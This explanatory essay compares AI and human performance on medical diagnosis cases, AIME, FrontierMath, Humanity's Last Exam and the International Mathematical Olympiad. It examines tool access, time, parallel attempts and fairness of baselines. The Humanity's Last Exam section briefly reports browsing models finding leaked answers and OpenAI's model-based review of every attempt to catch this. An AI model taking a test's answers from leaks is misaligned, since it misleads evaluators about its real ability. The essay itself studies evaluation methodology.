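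References may have helped so little because people have to know what to look up. One patient in the 2026 study had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Someone who suspects scurvy can confirm in a minute that it fits these symptoms. Suspecting it is harder, because it required connecting the gums with the patient's stomach-bypass surgery and a diet with almost no fruit. According to DoNews, GPT-5 on its own missed the connection too. It investigated nerve disease and settled on a vague explanation with several causes. With the five roles, the system considered scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it.

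The physicians with references ordered tests costing an average of $4,725 per case, compared with $5,430 for MAI-DxO without a budget. The unaided physicians had spent $2,963 in 2025. Perhaps reading about possible diseases leads people to test for more of them, though the two studies' figures may not be directly comparable. A budgeted version of MAI-DxO scored 80.9% at $2,241 per case, less than half what the physicians with references spent.

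### How much the scaffold added in 2026

GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal's cases, about 43 points higher than the physicians with references. Adding the panel raised its score to 83.2%, but the panel's main contribution was again to cut costs, by almost $3,000 per case.

The scaffold's value varied a great deal from model to model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, gives two further results from the study:

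| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 |

GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on its own, which is evidence against a simple account in which scaffolds matter less as models improve. Microsoft's researchers said that gains shrink as scores approach the maximum. That fits GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 started lower and ended higher. The short, simple baseline prompt may have suited the newer model less well, in which case part of the 15-point gain reflects the weakness of the prompt.

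GPT-5.5 also came out in April 2026, after the journal had published all the cases, so memorised answers are a greater risk here than in the 2025 study. The model's 72% score does not suggest that it had memorised the answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model from 2025, may have the most informative result. Without the panel of five simulated doctors or any references, it scored 10 points higher than physicians who had textbooks and the internet. The panel is therefore not needed to explain why AI systems beat these physicians on this test.

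### Generalists, panels and a chat window

Microsoft has not equalised the differences between the two sides other than access to references. The most serious is the choice of physicians. The journal's cases cover the whole of medicine, and Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master them all. In their example of a complex cancer, a primary care physician would form some first ideas and send the patient to an oncologist, who would order the advanced tests. SDBench doesn't allow referrals, so a generalist who correctly recognised that a patient needed a kidney specialist would get no credit without also making the diagnosis.

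Specialists would surely do better on cases in their own field. No one has measured how much better, or what a hospital team would score, so the 36% can't represent the medical profession as a whole. Whether an individual or a team is the right comparison depends on the claim being made (discussed in a later section). The test conditions are closer to those of a rural clinic with one generalist and no specialist within reach, and Nori and colleagues mention such settings as places where the system might be useful.

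Simulating a panel of five gives the system less of an advantage over a lone physician than a real team of five would have. The five roles share one model, so they can't pool separately learned knowledge as a real team does. The panel mostly makes the model reconsider its first idea, and removing it from GPT-5 lowers the score by only about four points.

The effect of the interface is harder to dismiss. Physicians normally see how ill a patient looks and examine him. In SDBench they typed questions to a language model and read its replies, which is unusual in medical practice but routine for a language model. The need to give the gatekeeper exact test names may also have slowed physicians down, while MAI-DxO had a role, Dr. Checklist, that helped it avoid invalid orders. Microsoft could have tested how much the interface mattered by giving physicians the same cases in a more familiar form,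 such as a live interview with an actor playing the patient.

Nori and colleagues tested one difference in the interface. MAI-DxO could ask up to five questions or order up to three tests in a single turn, whereas the physicians worked through theirs one at a time. When the researchers limited MAI-DxO to one question or test per turn, its accuracy on the 56 newest cases stayed at 83.9%, and its costs fell from $5,084 to $3,991. Batching therefore didn't improve accuracy, and the researchers had kept it because clinicians told them it was more realistic.

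MAI-DxO also had advantages in practice and time. Microsoft's team refined it on the 248 older cases and could see which designs worked. The physicians never found out whether their diagnoses were right, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. They had no time limit in 2025, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A physician who wanted to solve a case that takes the journal several pages to describe might spend an evening reading.

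All of these differences probably lowered the physicians' scores, though a better chat window and more time seem unlikely to account for 47 points. Specialist knowledge could account for much more, but Microsoft has not tested its effect.

### Emergency cases

The journal's cases were also a weak test of everyday medicine because none of the patients was healthy or had a trivial condition. Nobody could therefore measure how often a system would diagnose a serious illness in a patient who didn't have one. In 2026 Microsoft added 325 emergency department cases that were more typical. Physicians correctly diagnosed 47% of them, and MAI-DxO 80%.

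The 33-point gap is smaller than either gap on the journal's cases, as one would expect if part of the earlier lead came from giving generalists specialist problems. Emergency cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, so that mismatch is less likely to explain the remaining gap. The scaffold made almost no difference here. GPT-5 did about as well alone as with the panel, at a similar cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way.

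These are still simulated encounters built from old records, and EconoTimes notes that they don't show whether the system would improve decisions or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO while also receiving their normal care, which Сизов says includes triage, examination and specialist consultations. Researchers will then compare the system's recommendations with those of the physicians, who this time will see their patients in person and be able to consult colleagues.

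### Google's medication questions

Google has also tested physicians with and without references, on a narrower task. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025) introduced RxQA, multiple-choice questions about medicines, drawn from official US and British drug references and checked by pharmacists. Physicians answered 48% correctly without references and 61% with them. Google's medical system, AMIE, answered 73% correctly.

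References closed 13 of the 25 points here, or just over half of the gap, compared with less than a quarter on Microsoft's cases. The task probably explains most of this difference. Someone asked for a drug's maximum dose can look it up under the drug's name, but a physician seeing a patient with bleeding gums and weak legs isn't given a heading to look under. The share of the gap that references close on one test is therefore a poor guide to the share on another, even when both tests are medical.

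AMIE also improved when it had access to drug information, so the fair comparison for the physicians' 61% is AMIE's score with the same references.

### The Harvard and Beth Israel study

In April 2026, six months before Microsoft's paper, *Science* published *Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, by Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel. The paper tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a series of experiments. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed physicians.

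One experiment used 143 of the journal's cases and scored answers much more generously than SDBench does. The model received the full case presentation and listed possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in about 78% of cases, but the model put it first in only about 52%. Nori and colleagues criticise this kind of test because it accepts any of several answers and because it provides all the information at once, so the test-taker never has to decide what to ask. The 26-point gap between the two scores shows how much accepting several answers can matter. A list of possibilities is useful to a doctor who wants a second opinion, but the 78% is not comparable with a score for a single committed diagnosis.

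The distinction matters because these models have a known tendency to commit to a diagnosis too early. M3 Global Research reports that another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, found that they did this when the evidence was uncertain and there were several competing explanations. Nori and colleagues saw the same problem in o3, and Dr. Challenger is meant to counteract it.

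Another experiment gave the model and two attending physicians the same text from the records of real patients in Beth Israel's emergency department, so it matched the information on both sides better than most. In one case, the model correctly identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as the likely cause of the patient's condition. With only the triage notes, the model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians. By hospital admission, when the records contained much more, the model reached 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) therefore suggests using such models for second opinions early in a patient's care, when information is scarce, and only as an adjunct until trials have tested them.

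The scoring of the triage notes is open to dispute. The two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, and the experiment asked for the eventual diagnosis. An emergency doctor reading the same notes has the more urgent job of deciding what might kill the patient in the next few hours. Someone could identify that danger and still score badly for missing the eventual diagnosis, or score well without identifying the danger.

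Brodeur and colleagues also compared o1 with physicians who had references, taking the human scores from earlier trials. In those trials, some physicians used conventional resources, such as search engines and medical reference services, and others also had GPT-4. On five cases about managing a patient's treatment, the median scores were 34% for physicians with conventional resources, 41% for those who also had GPT-4, and 89% for o1. Graders awarded points from a checklist, which favours long and thorough answers. A model can write these easily, while a physician in a timed trial has to choose what to leave out.

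On a set of diagnostic cases from the earlier trials, physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 74%, and those who also had GPT-4 reached 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so using it could have raised the physicians' score by 18 points, but the gain was only two.

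## Code and web access in mathematics tests: AIME and FrontierMath

In the 2026 version of Microsoft's diagnosis study, some of the physicians had textbooks and the internet, while the AI system had no search tool. In mathematics, AI systems have more often had the tools, and developers have published enough scores with and without them to show roughly how much they improve results. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, bans all computing aids, so its human scores all come from students working with pencil and paper. On FrontierMath, a much harder test written for AI systems, the human teams had laptops, code and the internet.

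### What a short program does to an AIME problem

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites students to the AIME if they did well in one of its easier contests. They get three hours for 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They may use a ruler, a compass and a protractor, but no calculator or computer. The MAA says every problem can be solved with pre-calculus methods. Students get a point for each correct answer, regardless of how they found it.

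A program that finds the answer by brute force would get the same credit as an elegant argument. This can matter a lot, as in the last problem on one of the two 2025 AIME papers. The task is to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers (a, b, c), none larger than 729 (3^6), for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 2,187 (3^7). The answer is the last three digits of that count.

A student has to start from remainders on division by 9. The cube of a multiple of 3 leaves 0, and any other cube leaves 1 or 8. Three cubes therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or if exactly one is and the cubes of the other two leave 1 and 8. In the second case there are 3 places for the multiple of 3, 243 values it can take and 486 values for the next number. The last number is then fixed, because no two non-multiples of 3 in this range have cubes with the same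 remainder on division by 2,187. That gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples. In the first case the student divides everything by 27 and runs the same argument on smaller numbers, which gives 531,441. The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735.

Someone with a computer can skip all of this:

```python
N = 0
for a in range(1, 730):
    for b in range(1, 730):
        for c in range(1, 730):
            if (a**3 + b**3 + c**3) % 2187 == 0:
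                N += 1
print(N % 1000)
```

The program does little more than restate the question in code, so writing it requires no knowledge of the remainders of cubes. It tries all 387 million triples and prints 735 within minutes.

Problem 6 on the same paper, by contrast, involves a circle of radius 3 that touches all four sides of an isosceles trapezoid with area 72. The parallel sides have different lengths, r and s, and the student must find r² + s². The height is the circle's diameter, 6, so the parallel sides average 72/6 = 12 and r + s = 24. When a circle touches all four sides, opposite sides have equal sums, so the two slanted sides also total 24 and each is 12 long. By the Pythagorean theorem, ((r − s)/2)² = 12² − 6² = 108, so (r − s)² = 432 and r² + s² = (24² + 432)/2 = 504.

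Code barely helps with this problem because the two lengths are irrational, so a search over whole numbers would never find them. A program could solve the equations, but once the solver has written them down, only a minute of arithmetic remains.

AIME problems generally get harder as the test goes on. In this pair, a computer removes nearly all the difficulty from the problem meant for the strongest students and almost none from the one of medium difficulty. Code can simplify many counting and number theory problems this way, but fewer geometry problems.

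### The same models with and without Python

OpenAI (2025) announced its models o3 and o4-mini in April of that year with AIME scores close to perfect: 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini, both with a Python interpreter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the scores of the same two models without tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds both figures for a pair of open-weight models, at three settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. All the scores are for the 2025 exam:

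| Model and reasoning effort | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 37.1% | 57.5% | 20.4 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 22.5 | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 72.1% | 90.4% | 18.3 | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 58% |
| o3, high | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7.0 | 84% |
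| gpt-oss-120b, high | 92.5% | 97.9% | 5.4 | 72% |
| o4-mini, high | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 93% |

Tools add fewer points when the unaided score is higher. They account for almost a third of gpt-oss-120b's final score at low reasoning effort and about a twentieth at high effort. The 6.8 points that o4-mini gains from tools equal about one question on a 15-question test.

Python appears to be no less useful to strong models, since at high effort the tools removed most of the remaining errors (last column). The gain in points shrinks because a model that already scores 92.7% has only 7.3 points left to gain. An ablation on a nearly solved test will therefore always make a tool look unimportant, even if the tool could matter a great deal on a harder test. The benefit also depends on the type of question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, tools never raised gpt-oss-120b's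 score by more than one point, although the model still got at least a fifth of the questions wrong.

Longer reasoning raised these models' scores more than tools did. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b rose 42 points, from 50.4% at low effort to 92.5% at high effort, while adding tools at low effort raised its score by 22.5 points. OpenAI attributes the models' mathematical strength to very long chains of reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote more than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per AIME problem on average. A model that writes this much can work through cases one by one, much as a program would. So even an AI system's "unaided" score depends on how long the system is allowed to reason.

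OpenAI said in its April announcement that having a computer makes the AIME meaningfully easier, and that scores with tools should not be compared with those of models without them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeated the warning in August. Both warnings concern comparisons between models, but they apply at least as strongly to comparisons with students, since a student would have been disqualified for running the program above, which the test conditions allowed o4-mini to do.

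The AIME fills three cells of the four-cell table in the first section. Students supply H0 (humans without tools) every year, and OpenAI has published A0 and A1 (AI without and with tools). H1 (humans with tools) is empty because the exam's rules don't allow computers, so AIME results can't show how much a laptop would help a good student. Judging by problem 15, it could help a student who can program solve several more questions.

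By the end of 2025, this gap in the evidence no longer affected the verdict on the AIME. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 100% on the 2025 exam without tools, so Python could not have raised the score. The problems had been public for ten months, and the model may have seen some of them in training. This is less of a concern for the gpt-oss models, whose knowledge cutoff is June 2024, before the 2025 exam was given. They had already scored above 91% without tools.

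### People with laptops: the FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath to be hard for both machines and people. Its 300 problems range from advanced undergraduate work to questions that Fields Medal winners find challenging. Like the AIME, it checks only final answers, not proofs. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition the group held at MIT in 2025 to obtain a human baseline. The roughly forty participants included undergraduates with very strong contest records and people with a doctorate or graduate training in mathematics. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems.

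The teams could use the internet and write code in any language, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The best three teams won prizes of up to $1,000, and everyone else received $150.

| Test-taker | Share of the 23 problems solved | Number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% | 3 |
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 22% | 5 |
| Best team | 26% | 6 |
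| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

o4-mini beat the average team by about half a problem and lost to the best team by one. Epoch AI called this roughly level, which is fair for a test of 23 problems. Every problem that o4-mini solved, some team had solved too.

The human teams may even have had better tools than the models, since every team had a browser and the models that Epoch AI tested on its own software at the time had no web search. Epoch AI also chose problems to suit the participants, so that the test would compare reasoning and not the models' much broader knowledge. Seven were general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen came from four fields in which some participants had specialised. Epoch AI thought that AI systems were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, which covers far more mathematics than any one person knows.

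It is harder to say which side had the advantage in time. o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem, or two to eight hours for the whole set if it worked through them one at a time. The teams' 4.5 hours fall within that range, but each team had 18 to 22.5 person-hours, or nearly an hour per problem. That isn't much for research-level mathematics. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone, and Epoch AI thought it very possible that more time would have raised the human scores substantially. It is less clear that o4-mini would have gained as much.

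The average also understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four specialist fields. A team without a topologist was likely to fail the topology problems, however able its members were. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it corrects for this, but it gives humans up to eight attempts, much like pass@8, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance on these 23 problems at between 20% and 30%.

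Epoch AI later ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the full benchmark. It solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 43% at least once in eight runs. That 14-point gain is close to the 16 points by which the eight teams together beat the average team. The two gains are only loosely comparable because the problems and the model were different, but they suggest that the teams' combined score of 35% is better compared with an AI score from several attempts.

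### How the human score became 30% or 52%

The competition's problems were harder than FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI sorts its problems into three tiers, and 70% of those in the competition came from the hardest, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. To estimate what people would score on the full benchmark, it worked out their success rate in each tier and then weighted the tiers by their share of the full set:

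estimated score = 0.20 × (Tier 1 rate) + 0.40 × (Tier 2 rate) + 0.40 × (Tier 3 rate)

For the average team, this raised the score from 19% to about 30%. For the eight teams together, it rose from 35% to 52%. The published totals fit only one plausible breakdown of the eight problems that the teams solved between them:

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Solved by at least one team | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark |
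|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, undergraduate | 4 | 4 | 17% | 20% |
| 2, graduate | 3 | 2 | 13% | 40% |
| 3, research | 16 | 2 | 70% | 40% |

With those numbers the sum is 0.20 × 4/4 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16 = 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.52.

This calculation depends heavily on Tier 2, where three problems represent 40% of the benchmark. Each of them counts for 13 percentage points of the estimate, while each Tier 3 problem counts for 2.5. If the teams had missed one more Tier 2 problem, the estimate would have been 38% instead of 52%.

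Epoch AI also distrusted the adjustment because it gave o4-mini too high a score. Applying the same weights to o4-mini's competition results gave about 37%, nearly double the 19% it had scored on the actual benchmark. This was the only adjusted score that could be checked against a real one. Epoch AI suspected that the competition's easier problems were easier than others in the same tiers, but it could not correct for that afterwards. If the human figures are too high by the same factor, 30% becomes about 15% and 52% becomes about 27%. That puts o4-mini's 19% between the two human figures, as its 22% was in the competition.

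Despite these doubts, Epoch AI settled on 30–50% as the most informative human baseline and expected AI systems to pass it unambiguously by the end of 2025. OpenAI reported scores of 26.3% for GPT-5 with Python in August and 40.3% for GPT-5.2 in December. The best published score at the end of the year was therefore in the middle of the range. It is unclear whether that score passes the human baseline, because the range depends on an adjustment that Epoch AI itself did not trust, applied to the results of people who had only one afternoon.

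### What web search added

All the teams in the competition had internet access, so their results can't be used to measure how much it helped them. There is slightly more evidence for AI systems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham pooled 127 runs by many models and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. Only one of the models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, could search the web. Its 16 runs solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one such problem.

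Burnham thought web search was the likely reason. FrontierMath has no problems whose answers can simply be looked up, but some require adapting an obscure result, which gives an advantage to a model that can find the paper. The effect is modest, since 14 problems are 5% of the benchmark, and it appears only across many attempts. In a single run, ChatGPT Agent averaged 27%, slightly below GPT-5's 29% without search. Over 16 runs each, ChatGPT Agent led 49% to 45%. The two systems differ in more than web access, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

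Tier 4, a separate set of 50 research problems that can take experts weeks, allows a rough comparison of results with and without web search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems that are not public. The model solved six in the ordinary web app, with search and code. It also solved six on Epoch AI's own software, which did not offer web search at the time. The two runs solved eight different problems between them. Search therefore made no visible difference to the total, but with scores this low, noise could easily have hidden a real effect of one or two problems.

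Epoch AI regards web search as legitimate on FrontierMath because the problems are private and mathematicians routinely look up papers. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. This access does not appear to have helped GPT-5 Pro, since five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

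Whether the best AI systems can match a team of mathematicians for an afternoon is now an outdated question. In May 2026, Burnham wrote an obituary for classic reasoning benchmarks. He argued, as summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that a new test must give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, short, easy to grade, and something human experts still do better. FrontierMath kept the first three. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a new record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks.

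That month Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. The conditions now favor humans, since mathematicians have had years, libraries, colleagues and computers for these problems, while the AI system has a spending limit. But the human score of zero is not an ordinary human baseline, because the set excludes every Erdős problem that people have solved.

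### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers many subjects besides mathematics, and developers often report the scores their models achieve on it with tools. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and the final version has 2,500. Several leading models had to answer a question incorrectly before a human reviewer looked at it. Low initial scores were therefore guaranteed, and they are weak evidence of how far AI was behind people.

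The organisers also tried to make web search useless. As Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it. They then checked these by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find. Tools still help a great deal:

| Model | Without tools | With search and Python | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7% | 42.7% | 17.0 |
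| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% | 13.4 |

The organisers had screened the questions with the search models of early 2025, and later models are much better at following leads from one source to the next. Part of the gain could also come from leaks, because the questions are public. OpenAI found that a model with a browser sometimes came across the exact answer, such as in a blog post about sample questions. It blocked the sites where it had seen this happen and had another model review every attempt. An attempt counted as wrong if the tested model had opened a page whose main purpose was to give the answer to that question. The model could use manuals, papers and articles that a diligent person might consult, even if they happened to contain the answer.

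The same rule would work for people, and a comparable human baseline would need it. Specialists would answer questions in their own fields with a search engine and Python, and someone would check where they had looked. Neither the paper's main text nor the leaderboard, which ranks 55 models, gives a score for people under these or any other conditions.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that human experts score around 90% in their own domains, compared with a best AI score of 48.4% in February 2026. It gives no sample, time limit or list of permitted tools for the human figure, so that figure can't serve as a human baseline for AI scores achieved with search and Python.

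It also looks too high. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on about 15% of the questions, so a specialist marked against those answers should struggle to get much above 85%, even with unlimited time. A figure for experts "in their own domains" also doesn't describe any one person. Covering the exam would take dozens of specialists, each answering a small part, while the 48.4% is the score of one system that answered questions in every subject.

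## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026: from days of computing to contest time

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for each country's best school students, allows even fewer aids than the AIME. Under its *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They work alone and may bring only writing and drawing instruments. The rules ban books, tables, calculators, computers and phones, as well as protractors, which the AIME permits. Contestants can send the jury written questions in the first half hour, but they can't talk to each other or to their team leader. The organisers generally refuse requests for extra time or a computer to type on, because other contestants could benefit from them too.

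Each of the six IMO problems requires a full proof and is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. A program that counts cases can suggest the right answer to some problems, but an answer without a proof earns few points. Contestants are ranked by score, and at most about half win medals. Gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a 1:2:3 ratio, so gold goes to roughly the top twelfth. The threshold for gold was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

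### 2024: formal proofs over several days

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's Olympiad problems: AlphaProof for algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold, under conditions very different from the contestants'.

People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. AlphaProof used Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Contestants also get the problems in their own language, but in ordinary prose, so they have to work out the exact objects and conditions that a Lean version spells out. The formal translation was probably a smaller advantage than the extra time, because the translators didn't supply any ideas for the proofs, but the systems couldn't have started without it.

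According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from a company that makes an AI coding agent, DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. If none of the three slower proofs was ready within a 4.5-hour contest session, DeepMind would have scored seven points under contest time limits, which earns a student an honourable mention.

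Lean also checked whether each of AlphaProof's steps was valid, so the system could try a vast number of steps and keep the ones that worked. A contestant who makes a subtle mistake doesn't find out until the marks arrive. The checker also had a disadvantage. Contestants often get a point or two for useful progress on a problem they can't finish, but DeepMind's systems got nothing for the two problems they didn't solve.

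Google DeepMind said that AlphaProof continued training during the contest, generating variations of the problems and training on its own proofs of them until it found a full solution. A student can also try simpler versions of a problem, but only a handful in an afternoon.

### 2025: ordinary language within contest time

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. Both read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything and no checker confirmed the steps. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said the model had followed the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. According to The Express Tribune, Google said Gemini had also kept to the 4.5-hour limit. Of the 630 students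 who competed that year, 67 reached gold level.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found Google's result much more impressive than the one from 2024 because a single model had reached gold in the allotted time without manual translation of the problems. Harmonic, a start-up, posted formal proofs of five problems in Lean, and ByteDance solved four. But the mathematician Emily Riehl notes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that systems writing formal proofs still needed specially written questions and days of computing.

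OpenAI and Google disclosed much less about parallel attempts than about time and tools. Google said Gemini used "parallel thinking", which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Google also said it gave Gemini access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. Those solutions were reference material if Gemini could consult them during the test, but closer to the past papers that every contestant studies if it only trained on them. OpenAI credited part of its result to using more computing while the model reasons, and its researcher Noam Brown said on a podcast soon afterwards that the system was multi-agent. Neither company said how many copies or attempts it had used, or how its system chose what to submit.

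The grading was also less formal than the word "gold" suggests. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, while Google obtained official certification. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the IMO's markers was sceptical of any claim that coordinators had verified AI results. Company representatives with laptops had approached coordinators at the closing party and asked them to assess proofs on the spot, without the confidential marking schemes and discussion used for students' scripts. No formal rules governed AI entries. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped.

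Both companies published their proofs, so mathematicians can check the marks for themselves. The proofs can't show how many failed attempts came before them.

### Tao's thought experiment

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded to the announcements on social media in July 2025. He argued that it is a mistake to treat an AI tool's capability as a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help the tool gets and with how people report the results. To illustrate this, he imagined a normal national team of six students, with a team leader who is often a professional mathematician, and then changed the format of the contest:

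- The students get several days for each problem. Or they keep the 4.5 hours, but the leader puts them in an expensive, power-hungry time machine in which months or years go by.
- The leader rewrites the questions beforehand in a form that the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.
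- The leader points them towards promising approaches and steps in when someone spends too long on a hopeless one.
- Each student hands a solution to the leader, who submits the best one and throws away the rest.
- If no solution is good enough, the leader submits nothing, and the public never learns that the team took part.

The students still write every solution that the leader submits. But Tao thought a team that might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the other rules, with no change in ability. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and students, unless someone other than the competitors had set the test conditions.

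This describes the 2024 result very well, because DeepMind's systems had days, rewritten questions and a proof assistant. It describes the 2025 results less well. OpenAI's and Google's systems worked from the official questions within contest time, with no calculator, proof checker or internet, so they had none of the three aids that most obviously separated AlphaProof from a contestant.

The time machine, the teamwork and the leader's choice of answers remain, because a company can supply all three by running many copies of a model at once. Riehl made the same complaint about best-of-n, which she compared to several students working separately and then meeting to pick one solution. Google's general tips were also a mild form of the leader's advice. A company can also withdraw silently by not reporting a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes a contestant's zero. That makes AI companies as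 a group look more successful than they are, but it can't explain how one system wrote five correct proofs.

### Elapsed time and total working time

If n copies of a model run for a whole session, the elapsed time is 4.5 hours and the total working time is

n × 4.5 hours.

A contestant works alone and has 4.5 hours for three problems, an average of 1.5 hours each. An AI system can run one copy on each problem for the full session, which gives 13.5 hours of work. With 100 copies on each problem, it can do 300 × 4.5 = 1,350 hours of work in a session and 2,700 over the two days while still keeping to the 4.5-hour limit. A contestant works nine hours over the same two days, and one person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to put in 2,700.

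Suppose a single copy of a model has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem. If copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real copies tend to get stuck in the same places, so the true figure would be lower. The system also has to recognise the correct proof among the wrong ones, and in 2025 it had no answer key or Lean checker.

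### Nvidia's gold medal in 2026

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google could say what n was in 2025, but Nvidia's researchers published the details for one system at the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an official entry built on Nvidia's Nemotron model. The entry worked in ordinary language without tools, a proof checker or the internet. It scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

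The system used three differently trained versions of Nemotron. For each problem, they first wrote 384 attempted proofs, guided by eight prompts that suggested general strategies, such as looking for a counterexample or breaking the proof into smaller results. Two of the versions then judged every attempt 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system used up to 16 of the best attempts and the judges' criticisms to write 192 revised ones. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds. At the end, all three versions scored up to three finalists per problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest average score.

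This closely resembles Tao's modified team. The copies learn from each other's failed attempts, the researchers give some general advice in advance, and a selector submits one proof out of hundreds.

The contest run used 4,785 processor-hours in two 4.5-hour sessions, or about 530 processors running at once on average. Processor-hours don't convert into student-hours, but the amount of text gives some idea of the scale. The system wrote 2.31 billion tokens, including its judgments, which would have taken a single copy about 535 days at an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second. Even the submitted proof of Problem 1 came after 5.6 million tokens, or 31 hours at that speed.

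All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes, after less than a third of the computing, and the rest of the contest time added no points. The researchers let the search run past the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours it found a better answer to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points instead of one. The answer to Problem 3 did not improve.

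Extra attempts by the same version didn't help much either. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score of its top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by a differently trained version to the original 128 raised the score to 159, at about the same cost as the doubling.

### What selection would do for students

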